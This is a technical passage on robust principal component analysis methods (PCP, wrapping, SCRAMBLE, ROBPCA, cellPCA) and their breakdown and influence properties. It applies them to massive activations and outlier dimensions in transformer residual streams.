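The low-rank part must be spread out. Let $L=U\Sigma V^\top$ be its singular value decomposition, with $n$ rows, $d$ columns and rank $r$, and let $e_i$ be the unit vector along axis $i$. For some number $\mu$, the condition requires

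$$\max_i\|U^\top e_i\|^2\le\frac{\mu r}{n},\qquad \max_j\|V^\top e_j\|^2\le\frac{\mu r}{d},\qquad \max_{i,j}|(UV^\top)_{ij}|\le\sqrt{\frac{\mu r}{nd}}.$$

The quantity $\|V^\top e_j\|^2$ is the share of coordinate axis $j$ that lies in the subspace spanned by the rows of $L$. These shares average $r/d$, so a small $\mu$ means that no share is far above that average.

The positions of the nonzero cells in $S$ must also be random, with every set of $m$ positions equally likely. The values in those cells can have any size and sign.

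Under these conditions, with $N=\max(n,d)$ and $\lambda=1/\sqrt N$, PCP recovers both parts exactly with probability at least $1-cN^{-10}$, provided that

$$r\le\frac{\rho_r\min(n,d)}{\mu(\log N)^2},\qquad m\le\rho_s\,nd.$$

Here $c$, $\rho_r$ and $\rho_s$ are positive constants whose values the theorem does not give. A fixed share of all cells can therefore have arbitrarily large errors. Exact recovery would also preserve the order of the directions, which most robust PCA guarantees do not cover. PCP does not centre the data, so the analyst would subtract the column means of $L$ before computing its components.

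Candès and colleagues tested this on square random matrices with 500 to 3,000 rows, a rank about 5% of the number of rows, and errors in 5% or 10% of the cells. PCP found the correct rank and the correct number of bad cells every time, with a relative error in $L$ of a few parts per million.

### Testing the conditions on massive activations

Massive activations occur in the same few coordinates rather than at random positions, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover them. PCP may still work on them, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

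An earlier result by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, which Candès and colleagues discuss, does not require the bad cells to be in random positions. For a square matrix of size $n$, it guarantees recovery for a suitable $\lambda$ if the largest number of bad cells in any row or column, multiplied by $\sqrt{\mu r/n}$, is below 1/12. If a text of 4,096 tokens gives a matrix with 4,096 columns and two massive activations in one row, the condition becomes $2\sqrt{\mu r/4096}<1/12$, or $\mu r<7.1$. Since $\mu$ is at least 1, the guarantee covers at most seven components, and only if they are spread almost perfectly evenly over the coordinates.

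Outlier dimensions violate the other condition. If a component of $L$ lies entirely along one coordinate, that coordinate's share is 1, so $\mu$ must be at least $d/r$. If there are at least as many tokens as coordinates, the rank limit then reduces to $(\log n)^2\le\rho_r$, which fails for any large matrix. Dividing each column by a robust scale before the split would reduce this problem.

Some practical evidence suggests that PCP tolerates clustered errors. Candès and colleagues applied it to 200 frames of an airport video, where people occupy connected patches rather than randomly scattered pixels. The low-rank part captured the background and the sparse part captured the moving pedestrians, but one person who stood still throughout ended up in the background. First tokens could cause a similar problem, because their extreme values repeat in the same coordinates from text to text.

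### When a repeated spike counts as sparse

Suppose $k$ rows have the same value $a$ in the same $c$ columns, and all other cells in those rows and columns are zero. This block has rank one, so either part could hold it. Its only nonzero singular value is $|a|\sqrt{kc}$, which is what it costs in $L$. In $S$ it costs $\lambda|a|kc$. The sparse part is cheaper when

$$\lambda\,|a|\,kc<|a|\sqrt{kc},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad kc<\frac{1}{\lambda^2}=\max(n,d).$$

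The size of the values cancels out, so a block of 10s and a block of 10,000s go to the same part.

This compares only the two extremes, and a solution could also divide the block between $L$ and $S$. To rule that out, call the block $B$ and move any nonzero matrix $H$ from the sparse part to the low-rank part. Let $\operatorname{sgn}B$ be the matrix of the signs of its cells, whose largest singular value is $\sqrt{kc}$. Then

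$$\|H\|_*+\lambda\|B-H\|_1\ \ge\ \lambda\|B\|_1+\|H\|_*\bigl(1-\lambda\sqrt{kc}\bigr).$$

Below the limit, the last bracket is positive, so moving anything raises the objective. This argument is a special case of the optimality test in the proof by Candès and colleagues. It also works for cells of unequal size or mixed sign, because neither can raise the largest singular value of the sign matrix above $\sqrt{kc}$. A similar argument shows that a block of equal cells above the limit goes entirely to $L$.

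In a matrix of 100,000 tokens and 4,096 coordinates, spikes of magnitude $|a|$ in the same two coordinates of one row per thousand form a block of 100 rows and 2 columns. Here $kc=200$, far below the limit of 100,000. The block would add $14.1|a|$ to PCP's objective in the low-rank part but only $0.63|a|$ in the sparse part, so PCP flags all 200 cells and adds no component for them.

Other blocks in a matrix of this size would go as follows.

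| Equal extreme values in | Rows | Columns | Cells | Part that holds them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coordinates, one row per thousand | 100 | 2 | 200 | Sparse |
| Two coordinates, one row in ten | 10,000 | 2 | 20,000 | Sparse |
| One coordinate, three rows in four | 75,000 | 1 | 75,000 | Sparse |
| Two coordinates, three rows in four | 75,000 | 2 | 150,000 | Low-rank |
| All coordinates, one row per thousand | 100 | 4,096 | 409,600 | Low-rank |

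The last line shows how PCP handles rows that are unusual as a whole. With these dimensions, 24 rows that share a deviation of equal size in every coordinate would still count as sparse, but 25 would form a component.

First tokens may combine both patterns, because the vector that creates their spikes can also have small entries in the other coordinates. Suppose it adds 400 to two coordinates and 0.4 to each of the remaining 4,094, in one row per thousand, and the rest of the matrix is zero. The low-rank part then holds all the small entries and an amount $x$ of each spike, where

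$$x=\sqrt{0.001}\,\sqrt{4{,}094\times0.4^2+2x^2}\approx0.8.$$

PCP would flag the spikes and remove 399.2 from each spike of 400, but it would keep a component specific to first tokens. If the ordinary cells in the matrix also had a typical size of 0.4, this component would account for about 0.1% of those cells' total squared length, so it would rank below any ordinary component with a larger share.

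These calculations leave out the ordinary activations in the same rows and columns as the spikes. If an ordinary component already has large entries in the spiking coordinates, extending it to cover part of a spike can add less to the objective than creating a new component. This matters most for outlier dimensions, which share their rows with nearly everything else in the matrix.

PCP also has no term for noise. Activations are not exactly a low-rank matrix plus a few extreme entries, but PCP has to assign every small deviation to one part or the other. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, allowed small noise in every cell and proved that the error in the low-rank part $L$ is then at most proportional to the noise level. They still assumed that the large errors are sparse.

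The limit also depends on $\lambda$. Candès and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda$ when the bad cells are known to be very rare, which lets PCP recover matrices of higher rank. Doubling $\lambda$ would lower the limit in the example from 100,000 cells to 25,000, still far more than 200.

PCP is slow because it has to compute a partial singular value decomposition at every step. In 2009, a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix took about three minutes, and the airport video, with 25,344 pixels per frame, took 43 minutes and 806 steps.

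### Wrapping each column

Wrapping requires only one decomposition. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data*, first compute a robust centre $\hat\mu_j$ and scale $\hat\sigma_j$ for each column, then replace every cell by

$$x_{ij}^*=\hat\mu_j+\hat\sigma_j\,\psi\!\left(\frac{x_{ij}-\hat\mu_j}{\hat\sigma_j}\right).$$

Here $\psi$, the function from which cellPCA computes its weights, acts on each cell's value rather than its residual. Values within 1.5 scale units of the centre, about 87% of a normally distributed column, stay the same. A value 3 units from the centre moves to 1.07 units, and any value beyond 4 units moves to the centre. An ordinary singular value decomposition of the centred result then gives the components.

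Wrapping turns a massive activation of 2,000 in a column with a scale of 1 into an average value. It adds almost no computing time. For 1,000 rows and 20,000 columns, computing all the correlations took 275 seconds with wrapping and 274 without.

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw demonstrated the method on a 23-second video of two men in a parking lot. Each of the 230 frames is a row with 921,600 columns, one for each of three colours at 640 by 480 pixels. The men produce bad cells in only a minority of columns, but they appear in every frame, so discarding contaminated rows would leave no data. A covariance matrix would have had about 850 billion entries, so they computed three components directly from the wrapped data, which took about two minutes on a laptop.

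The first component from wrapping described the background, while the one from classical PCA also picked up the men and some moving leaves. Cells with large residuals from the wrapped fit showed the men clearly. The classical residuals missed parts of one man and flagged many small pieces of background. Capping values at 1.5 scale units instead of wrapping them gave a result between the two. Capping leaves even the most extreme values with some influence, whereas wrapping removes it.

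The demonstration computed each frame's scores by projecting the original row, not the wrapped one, onto the components. This could cause trouble with activations. If a component has equal weight on 4,096 coordinates, each weight is 1/64, so a spike of 2,000 shifts the row's score by about 31. Hubert and colleagues warn in their review that such a projection can spread the effect of one bad cell over all the row's fitted values. Wrapping the row before projecting it, or computing its scores by weighted regression as cellPCA does, would avoid the problem.

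Like any column-by-column check, wrapping misses cells that are unusual only relative to the other cells in their row. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* recommends such checks only when bad cells can all be expected to be extreme in their own columns. Massive activations are extreme in this way, so wrapping should be enough to stop them from creating a component.

Wrapping can also remove real structure. Suppose 1% of tokens have values 5 scale units from the centre in the same 50 coordinates, because those tokens share a meaning. Wrapping moves these values to the centre, so the pattern disappears before the decomposition. CellPCA could keep these values if one of its components fits the pattern, since their residuals would then be small. But it might not find that component, because its starting fit relies on DDC, which also blanks extreme values column by column.

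### SCRAMBLE

*Cellwise robust and sparse principal component analysis* introduces SCRAMBLE, which uses wrapping only to find a starting point. It then minimises

$$\frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i,j}\hat\sigma_j^2\,\rho(r_{ij}/\hat\sigma_j)+\sum_{l}\lambda_l\,p(v_l),\qquad p(v)=(1-\alpha)\|v\|_1+\alpha\|v\|_2^2,$$

where $r_{ij}$ is a cellwise residual, $\hat\sigma_j$ is the median absolute residual in its column, $\rho$ is a robust loss, and $v_l$ holds the loadings of component $l$. The analyst sets $\alpha$, which mixes the two kinds of penalty. The first term limits the influence of each cell. The second pushes small loadings towards zero, so that each component involves fewer coordinates and is easier to interpret.

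Each step moves the loadings in the direction that lowers this sum, then makes them perpendicular and of length 1 again. Each gradient can be computed from a small random batch of rows, as in stochastic gradient descent, so the method does not need the whole matrix at once. That could help with millions of tokens, but the published timings only go up to 1,000 rows or 1,000 columns.

The simulations used tables of 50 rows by 10 columns and 100 rows by 500 columns. Each true component involved 4 coordinates in the small tables and 20 in the large ones. The experimenters then replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the rows or cells with outliers.

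With outlying rows, SCRAMBLE did better on every measure in the small tables than ROSPCA, a sparse method that downweights whole rows. In the large tables, the results depended on the starting point. One version started from the ranks of the values in each column, and with 20% of rows contaminated, the angle between its estimated subspace and the true one was about 0.75, on a scale where 1 is a right angle. Starting from wrapped data gave the best results when combined with a loss that ignores distant cells or limits their contribution.

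The tests with outlying cells compared SCRAMBLE with MacroPCA, which found the subspace very accurately in the small tables but cannot produce sparse loadings. SCRAMBLE gave the best overall results in the large tables, although its accuracy also fell as contamination increased. This time the rank-based start was more robust than wrapping. The true components were sparse in all these tests, which favours SCRAMBLE because it looks for sparse components.

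In a test on 56 infrared spectra of engine oil, six of which came from a different ageing process, SCRAMBLE needed 7 components, while ROSPCA needed 10 and wrongly marked four regular spectra as outliers. The spectra differed only around certain wavelengths, so judging whole rows discarded useful information.

SCRAMBLE projects each row with all its cells at full weight, as the video method does, so a massive activation can disturb the fitted values, and therefore the residuals, of the other coordinates. With one evenly spread component in 4,096 dimensions, a spike of 2,000 moves every other fitted value by about 0.5. With 30 spread-out components whose effects partly cancel, the typical shift is about 2.7, enough to make many ordinary cells in that row look suspicious. Zero loadings on the spiking coordinate prevent this shift, so the sparsity penalty would help if it removed that coordinate.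 However, the penalty would distort the real components if they involve thousands of coordinates. Setting every $\lambda_l$ to zero turns the penalty off.

### Downweighting whole rows

Casewise methods give each row a single weight. *ROBPCA* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Vanden Branden, 2005) combined two earlier approaches. Two of MacroPCA's steps come from ROBPCA: fitting a subspace to the rows closest to the bulk of the data, and finding the directions from a robust covariance matrix within that subspace. *PcaHubert* (Todorov) documents an R implementation of ROBPCA.

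ROBPCA works well when a few rows cause the distortion. One of its test datasets contains spectra at 226 wavelengths for 39 gasoline samples, six of which have added alcohol. Those six samples pulled the first component of classical PCA towards themselves and raised its eigenvalue to 0.13, compared with 0.01 in the robust fit. Classical PCA flagged only one of the six, and barely, while ROBPCA clearly identified all of them. First tokens in long texts are a similar case, since there are few of them and their rows have extremely large norms.

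Spherical PCA is simpler. In *Robust principal component analysis for functional data* (1999), Locantore, Marron and colleagues subtracted a robust centre, rescaled every row to length 1 and ran ordinary PCA. Lee and Vijayan prepared activations similarly, but rescaled the rows before subtracting the mean. *Generalized spherical principal component analysis* (Leyder, Raymaekers and Verdonck, 2024) reports that spherical PCA preserves the principal directions and their order under mild assumptions about the shape of the data. It does not preserve the eigenvalues, so explained variance has to be calculated separately.

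Rescaling limits the influence of a long row but does not remove it. If the extreme rows all point in nearly the same direction and make up a share $f$ of the tokens, they contribute about $f$ of the total squared length after rescaling. When only the first token of each 128-token text is extreme, this share is 0.8%, and an ordinary PC1 that explains 5% of the total stays first. With ten-token prompts the share is 10%, which is enough to displace that PC1.

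Leyder and colleagues generalise the method by letting the weight depend on the row's length in other ways. Some versions give zero weight to rows longer than a cutoff, which would remove first tokens much as Delisle and Tan's length filter does. The computation takes about as long as classical PCA. They advise caution when the number of columns is not small compared with the number of rows, because PCA estimates can then be unreliable even without outliers.

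All these methods downweight the ordinary cells in an extreme row along with the spike. A row of 4,096 cells with a typical size of 1 has a length of 64. A single spike of 2,000 raises that length to 2,001, so after rescaling, the ordinary cells are 31 times smaller than in a normal row, and their contribution to the covariance matrix falls by a factor of nearly 1,000. This hardly matters if it affects one row in 4,096, but it does matter in a model like Mixtral, where many more tokens have spikes. Neither the row weights nor the row lengths identify which coordinates contain the spikes.

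## How much contamination the fit survives

Methods that weight whole rows need a majority of clean rows, and scattered bad cells can leave hardly any. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the cells is bad, at random positions, and each row has $d$ cells, then a share $1-(1-\varepsilon)^d$ of the rows contains at least one bad cell. As calculated earlier, this share is 98% for 4,096 columns and $\varepsilon=0.1\%$. With the same number of columns, half the rows are affected when about one cell in 6,000 is bad.

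*Challenges of cellwise outliers* illustrates the resulting failure with a simulated series of 1,000 values. Each value depends on the previous three, with coefficients 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, and every seventh value is then replaced with 10. The regression table has one row for each value and its three predecessors, so a bad value usually appears in four rows. Only 14% of the values are bad, but they affect 57% of the rows. A regression method that discards whole rows estimated the coefficients as 0.73, 0.02 and 0.01, while a cellwise method got 0.52, 0.21 and 0.17.

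The even spacing made this worse, because bad values at random positions would have affected only about 46% of the rows. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the cells in each of $d$ columns is bad, the share of affected rows ranges from $\varepsilon$, when the bad cells all fall in the same rows, to $d\varepsilon$ (up to 100%), when they are spread over as many rows as possible. With 4,096 columns and 0.1% bad cells, anywhere from 0.1% to 100% of the rows could be affected.

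Massive activations are near the bottom of this range and much rarer than 0.1%. At 0.1%, a matrix of 4,096 tokens by 4,096 coordinates would have nearly 17,000 bad cells, whereas LLaMA2-7B has at most four massive activations, on two tokens. Even if every tenth token had two spikes, 90% of the rows would have none. The 98% figure therefore has little relevance to massive activations. It would matter only if other cells, scattered over most tokens, also deviated enough to distort the fit.

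### The breakdown value

A breakdown value is the smallest fraction of contamination that can make an estimate useless. For PCA, Hubert and colleagues consider every table $X^m$ that results from replacing at most $m$ cells in each column of $X$ with arbitrary numbers. If $X$ has $n$ rows and $\widehat P(X)$ is the fitted subspace, the cellwise breakdown value is

$$\varepsilon_n^*=\min\left\{\frac{m}{n}:\ \sup_{X^m}\ \mathrm{maxangle}\bigl(\widehat P(X^m),\widehat P(X)\bigr)=90^\circ\right\}.$$

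The definition counts bad cells per column, not over the whole table. A coordinate that spikes once per text contaminates 0.02% of its column when texts have 4,096 tokens, 0.8% when they have 128 and 10% when they have ten. The definition also covers bad rows, because replacing $m$ rows changes at most $m$ cells in each column. The breakdown value for rows is therefore at least as high as the one for cells.

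Ordinary PCA has the lowest possible breakdown value, $1/n$. Replacing one row with a sufficiently distant point, in a direction perpendicular to the clean subspace, pulls a component arbitrarily close to that direction. A single huge cell pulls a component onto that cell's coordinate axis. If 30 clean components spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, the axis is about 85 degrees from their subspace. This is almost as harmful as the distant row, but it may not count as breakdown. A high breakdown value therefore rules out complete failure up to some level of contamination, but it does not guarantee an accurate fit.

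Few PCA methods have a proved breakdown value that would be useful here. For methods that treat all rotations of the data alike, the cellwise breakdown value cannot exceed about $1/d$. *Modal Principal Component Analysis* (2020) proves a lower bound for replaced rows that depends on the data, with values of 9% and 20% in its two test settings. *Log-Ratio Propagation on the Simplex* (Templ, 2026) quotes a bound for a cellwise-robust PCA of compositional data, which are parts of a whole such as percentages. That bound is proportional to $1/D$, where $D$ is the number of parts, so it would be tiny for thousands of columns.

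CellMCD, a robust estimator of the covariance matrix, can tolerate bad cells in up to half of each column, or about a quarter with the recommended setting. But this guarantee only keeps the eigenvalues from becoming infinite or zero. The eigenvectors, which are the principal directions, could still rotate. CellMCD is also too slow for activations. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* reports 25 seconds for 1,000 rows and only 50 columns.

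The later paper *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much contamination cellPCA survives, assuming that the residual scales are fixed and no cells are missing. The bound on the number of bad cells per column has the form $\Delta/(2W)$ and depends on the data, so it is not a fixed percentage.

A bounded loss can guarantee that the fit won't turn by 90 degrees until a certain number of cells in each column have been replaced. Let $\Delta$ be the extra loss, on the clean data, of the best subspace at 90 degrees to the clean fit. Let $W$ be the most that any subspace's loss can change when one cell in each column changes. Replacing $m$ cells per column raises the clean fit's loss by at most $mW$ and lowers the loss of any subspace at 90 degrees to it by at most $mW$. Such a subspace can therefore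 match or beat the clean fit only if $2mW\ge\Delta$. With a squared loss, $W$ is infinite, so the argument gives no guarantee.

A rough calculation shows what this could mean for activations. Suppose the residuals have a scale of 1 in each of 4,096 columns, and ignore the row weights. Changing one cell changes the loss by at most 3.76, so $W$ is about 15,400. The cheapest rival replaces the weakest component in the fit with the strongest one left out. If their variances differ by 200, this costs about 100 per row, so breakdown requires bad cells in at least

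$$\frac{100}{2\times15{,}400}\approx0.3\%$$

of each column. First tokens stay below that level in texts of 4,096 tokens, but not in texts of 128.

This is pessimistic, because it allows bad cells in every column. If only two columns contain bad cells, $W$ falls to 7.5 and the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. The weak point is then the assumption of fixed scales, since a column's scale estimate can fail once half of its residuals are bad. The argument also applies to the global minimum of the objective, but the algorithm may stop at a local minimum.

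The regression paper also gives a 25% bound, but it is for the regression slope and assumes that the centre and subspace are already known. In simulations, the slope's error stayed low up to 30% contamination and began to rise at 40%.

That proof requires every direction in the subspace to involve several coordinates, so that a few bad cells cannot push a row's scores to infinity. A component that lies along a single outlier dimension violates this condition, because one bad cell in that coordinate can determine the row's score. The robust covariance step inside the subspace then has to limit that cell's effect on the principal directions.

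### The effect of a small amount of contamination

The influence function describes what happens when contamination is very rare. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the data moves to a fixed point $z$, the distribution changes from $H_0$ to $H_\varepsilon$, and the influence on an estimate $T$ is

$$\mathrm{IF}(z)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{T(H_\varepsilon)-T(H_0)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The casewise version moves whole rows to $z$, while the cellwise version moves each coordinate independently to its value in $z$. If the influence function is bounded, the effect per unit of contamination has a limit, however extreme $z$ is.

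Centofanti and colleagues illustrate cellPCA's influence functions for bad cells and bad rows with two normally distributed variables that have variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The one-dimensional principal subspace is the line on which the variables are equal. A bad cell's influence is bounded and falls to zero as its value becomes more extreme. The same holds for a bad row that moves away perpendicular to the line. But if a row moves out parallel to the line, at a small fixed distance from it, its influence grows without limit.

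Centofanti and colleagues call this harmless, because such a row is a good leverage point and agrees closely with the fitted line. The example's numbers bear this out. The variance is 1.9 along the line and 0.1 across it. Consider a row 100 units out along the line and 0.3 units to one side. Its residual is small enough for full weight, so the formulas of ordinary PCA describe its effect well. If one row in a thousand is at this point, the influence function predicts a rotation of

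$$0.001\times\frac{100\times0.3}{1.9-0.1}\approx0.017\text{ radians},$$

or about 1 degree. The actual rotation is only 0.15 degrees. It can never exceed 0.17 degrees, the angle at which the row itself appears from the centre, even if almost all rows move there. The further the row moves out, the smaller this angle becomes. The influence function misses this because it considers only the first trace of contamination.

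The regression paper describes the influence of both cells and rows on the subspace as bounded, which is too strong for rows in this example. In practice, the difference is small for the subspace. But with two or more components, a distant good leverage point could still reorder the directions within it, which this example cannot show.

### The simulations

Centofanti and colleagues tested cellPCA on tables with 100 rows and either 20 or 200 columns. The clean data were normally distributed, two components explained 90% of the variance, and every method fitted two components. For 200 columns, the paper lists variances of 105 and 73 for these components and about 0.1 for each of the others. (The covariance formula printed for the first design, $(-0.9)^{|j-k|}$, cannot produce these values, since its eigenvalues are all below 19.)

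They contaminated the tables in three ways:

- **Bad cells:** they added the same amount, between 0 and 6, to 20% of the cells, chosen at random. The columns had a standard deviation of about 1.
- **Bad rows:** they replaced 20% of the rows with points shifted along the first and third principal directions, by up to 9 units in each direction for 20 columns and 24 units for 200. The third direction is outside the true subspace.
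- **Both:** they used 10% bad cells and 10% bad rows together.

They then repeated everything with 20% of the cells missing. They ran each setting 1,000 times and reported the median angle between the fitted and true subspaces, and the prediction error on clean cells. When 20% of cells are bad, about 99% of rows contain at least one bad cell if there are 20 columns, and practically all do if there are 200.

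| Method | 20% bad cells | 20% bad rows | 10% of each, plus 20% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical PCA | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| ROBPCA | Fails | Works | Cannot run |
| cellPCA with row weights only | Fails | Works, slightly better than cellPCA | Fails |
| Principal component pursuit | Works | Fails | Cannot run |
| cellPCA with cell weights only | Works, almost the same as cellPCA | Fails | Fails |
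| MacroPCA | Works | Works | Works |
| cellPCA | Best | Close to best | Best |

For the missing data, Centofanti and colleagues used a version of classical PCA that can handle gaps. CellPCA did better than MacroPCA in every setting, which they attribute to weights that adapt as the fit changes. Results were similar for 20 and 200 columns, and for a second design with randomly generated correlation matrices.

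Principal component pursuit fails on bad rows, which is consistent with the earlier block calculation. In the larger tables, 20 rows that share a deviation across 200 columns form a block of 4,000 cells, far above the limit of 200, so the low-rank part tends to absorb the block.

On clean data, classical PCA was the most accurate, but cellPCA was only slightly worse. The paper plots the angles without listing them, so it gives no exact figure for the difference. Using both kinds of weight also reduced accuracy only a little compared with using only the kind a given setting required.

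### From simulated tables to activations

Massive activations are easier to handle than the simulated outliers because they are larger. In the simulations, the noise around the true subspace had a standard deviation of about 0.3 in each column. A cell shifted by more than about 1.3 is therefore over 4 standard deviations from its predicted value, and a good fit gives it a weight of 0. Smaller shifts are harder to handle because cells that keep part of their weight can still distort the fit. Massive activations are large enough to avoid this problem, but smaller deviations on the same tokens may not be.

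Massive activations are also rarer than the bad cells in the simulations, which make up about 20% of every column. Massive activations leave almost all columns clean, so DDC can predict the affected columns from clean ones, provided the two are correlated.

Larger samples help too. Centofanti and colleagues prove, under technical assumptions, that the random error in cellPCA's subspace shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of rows. Their proof requires independent rows, but tokens from the same text are not independent, so 100,000 tokens contain less information than 100,000 independent observations. Adding rows also does not correct the error caused by bad rows if their share stays the same.

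The size of an activation matrix need not prevent the use of cellwise-robust PCA. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* reports that MacroPCA took 14 seconds to find 10 components in a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, compared with 3 seconds for classical PCA. Centofanti and colleagues ran cellPCA on 205 thermal images of a volcanic area near Naples, each with 40,000 pixels. The resulting table has 8.2 million cells, about half as many as a matrix of 4,096 tokens by 4,096 coordinates.

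The thermal images also contain clustered outliers, which resemble the outliers in transformers more closely than randomly scattered ones do. Clouds of condensed vapour hid parts of the warm ground, and cellPCA flagged the affected regions as colder than expected. The unusual images came mainly from the first 23 and the last 65 in the series. The flags make physical sense, but nobody knows the true subspace for these images, so the accuracy of the fit cannot be measured.

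The main difficulty is that activations have more components, with variances that are closer together. In the larger simulated tables, the variance dropped from 73 for the second component to about 0.1 for the third, so the correct subspace was easy to identify. In Lee and Vijayan's activations, 30 components sometimes left more than half of the variance unexplained, so others of similar strength may lie just below the cut-off. Even mild contamination, or a different sample of text, could swap the 30th component for the 31st, which alone would bring the largest angle close to 90 degrees.

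Outlier dimensions are a separate problem, because large values can make up most of a column. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* notes that robust PCA excludes fully contaminated columns, because their loadings could not be determined.

### When a repeated pattern becomes a component

The simulations do not include the typical pattern of massive activations, in which the same few columns deviate together in many rows. The simulated bad cells were at random positions. The simulated bad rows shared a direction, but their deviation was spread over many columns. cellPCA coped when these rows made up 20% of the data, but the version with only cell weights failed, so the row weights were essential when a repeated deviation affected many cells.

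The earlier calculation for two spiking coordinates extends to patterns of any width. Suppose a pattern occurs in a share $f$ of the rows and moves $c$ coordinates at least 4 residual scales away from the fit. Again ignoring the row weights and assuming residual scales of 1, leaving the pattern out of the subspace costs about $3.76\,cf$ per row. Dropping an ordinary component with variance $\lambda$ costs about $\lambda/2$. The pattern can therefore displace that component when

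$$\lambda<7.5\,cf.$$

| Coordinates in the pattern | Share of tokens | Displaces components with variance below about |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4,096 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 1 in 128 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 in 128 | 6 |
| 4,096 | 1 in 4,096 | 7.5 |
| 4,096 | 1 in 128 | 240 |

The noise in this example has a total variance of 4,096, so a component with a variance of 240 is substantial. Two spikes of any size cannot displace it. A first-token row that deviates strongly in all its coordinates might displace it if the texts are short. Row weights make this less likely because they limit the penalty for leaving such a row out.

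The risk therefore depends less on the massive values than on the other entries of the fixed vector that the network adds to these tokens. If most of those entries are small compared with the ordinary variation in their columns, the pattern effectively involves only a few coordinates. But if hundreds of them are several times larger than that variation, the pattern could become a principal component, and cellPCA would no longer flag its cells.

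An analyst can look for this by checking whether any component has large scores almost only on first tokens or delimiters. The analyst can also compare fits of different ranks, as suggested earlier. If a pattern only barely made it into the subspace, it should drop out when the fit has one fewer component, and its cells should be flagged again. The comparison has to use whole subspaces because robust components are not nested. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* points out that in MacroPCA, the loadings of a two-component fit are not simply the first two of a three-component fit.

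## Why the choice of coordinates matters

Multiplying every row of an activation matrix by the same orthogonal matrix $R$ rotates the data. All lengths and angles stay the same, but the coordinates mix, so every cell gets a new value. Ordinary PCA returns the same subspace as before, rotated in the same way:

$$\widehat P(XR^\top)=R\,\widehat P(X).$$

CellPCA lacks this property, called orthogonal equivariance, because its loss function acts on each coordinate of a residual separately. For example, a 45-degree rotation can turn a residual of 5 in one coordinate and 0 in another into about 3.5 in both. The sum of squares stays at 25, but cellPCA's inner loss rises from 3.8 to 7.2.

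### A limit for methods that rotate with the data

This dependence on coordinates is the price of resisting scattered bad cells. Hubert and colleagues show that the cellwise breakdown value of any orthogonally equivariant PCA method is at most

$$\left\lceil\frac{n-1}{d}\right\rceil\Big/\,n\ \approx\ \frac1d.$$

With 100,000 tokens and 4,096 coordinates, 25 bad cells in each column are enough, or 0.025%.

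The proof changes one cell in each row so that every row lies on the same hyperplane $a^\top x=b$. Changing coordinate $j$ of row $x_i$ by $(b-a^\top x_i)/a_j$ moves the row onto the hyperplane. This works for any coordinate with $a_j\neq0$, so an adversary can vary the coordinate from row to row and spread the changes evenly over the columns. The adversary chooses a direction $a$ that lies in the clean principal subspace and has no zero entries, and sets $b$ so that one row is already on the hyperplane.

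Reflecting the data in the hyperplane perpendicular to $a$ leaves them unchanged, so an equivariant method must return a fit that the reflection also leaves unchanged. Such a fit either lies within the hyperplane or contains the direction $a$. The data do not vary along $a$, so a method that selects directions of variation will not include it. The new fit therefore lies within the hyperplane, and its largest angle to the clean subspace is 90 degrees.

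The changes need not be enormous. If $a$ is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each of its entries is 1/64 in size, and moving a row with a score of 10 along $a$ onto the hyperplane requires a change of 640 in one cell. After the changes, all rows lie on the same hyperplane, so no row stands out. But each row has one cell that is inconsistent with the other 4,095, and a method that examines individual cells can detect it.

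A cellwise method must therefore treat the given coordinates as special. This is natural for a table of medical measurements, where there is little reason to replace height and weight with two mixtures of them, but it needs justification for the residual stream.

### The argument against preferred axes

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* why the coordinates should not matter. Every layer reads from the residual stream through one learned matrix and writes to it through another. If we rotate the stream and apply the opposite rotation inside each reading matrix, the model computes the same function with different coordinates. The design therefore gives an individual coordinate, such as 1415, no role that a random direction could not fill.

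The argument makes a testable prediction. If a model represents each feature by a random direction, the feature's size spreads over all $d$ coordinates, with about $1/\sqrt d$ of it in each. The values in a row should then look like draws from a normal distribution. Elhage and colleagues tested this with kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

$$\kappa=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\left[(x_j-\bar x)^4\right]}{\left(\operatorname{mean}\left[(x_j-\bar x)^2\right]\right)^2}.$$

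A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis of the residual stream was far higher, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions out of 1,280. After a random rotation of the same activations, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3. The extreme values were therefore aligned with the coordinate axes, although nothing obvious in the architecture explains why.

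One possible cause of the heavy tails was LayerNorm, the normalisation step in many transformers. It depends slightly on the axes because it subtracts the mean over coordinates and rescales each coordinate separately. Replacing it with a version that works the same in any rotated basis did not remove the heavy tails. Rounding errors were another possible cause, but rotating the trained model barely changed its predictions.

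The most informative experiments added fixed random rotations to the model during training. In one version, all layers used the same rotation whenever they read from or wrote to the residual stream. The stream had a kurtosis of about 3, while the heavy tails appeared in the rotated coordinates in which the layers computed. In another version, every read and write had its own rotation, and the tails almost disappeared. Both models predicted text as well as the original. The outliers seem to develop when many layers use the same axes, and the model does not need them to predict text equally well.

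### How training creates preferred axes

Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm for language models, after ruling out other explanations. Adam divides the update to each weight by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. Because it rescales each weight separately, its updates depend on the choice of axes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does not do this rescaling.

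Later experiments support this suspicion. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models trained with different algorithms. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which also rescales the update to each weight. It was only 5.0 using SGD with momentum and 3.2 using SGD without it, although the SGD models needed eight times as much training. A LessWrong post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports the same contrast in a 12-million-parameter model.

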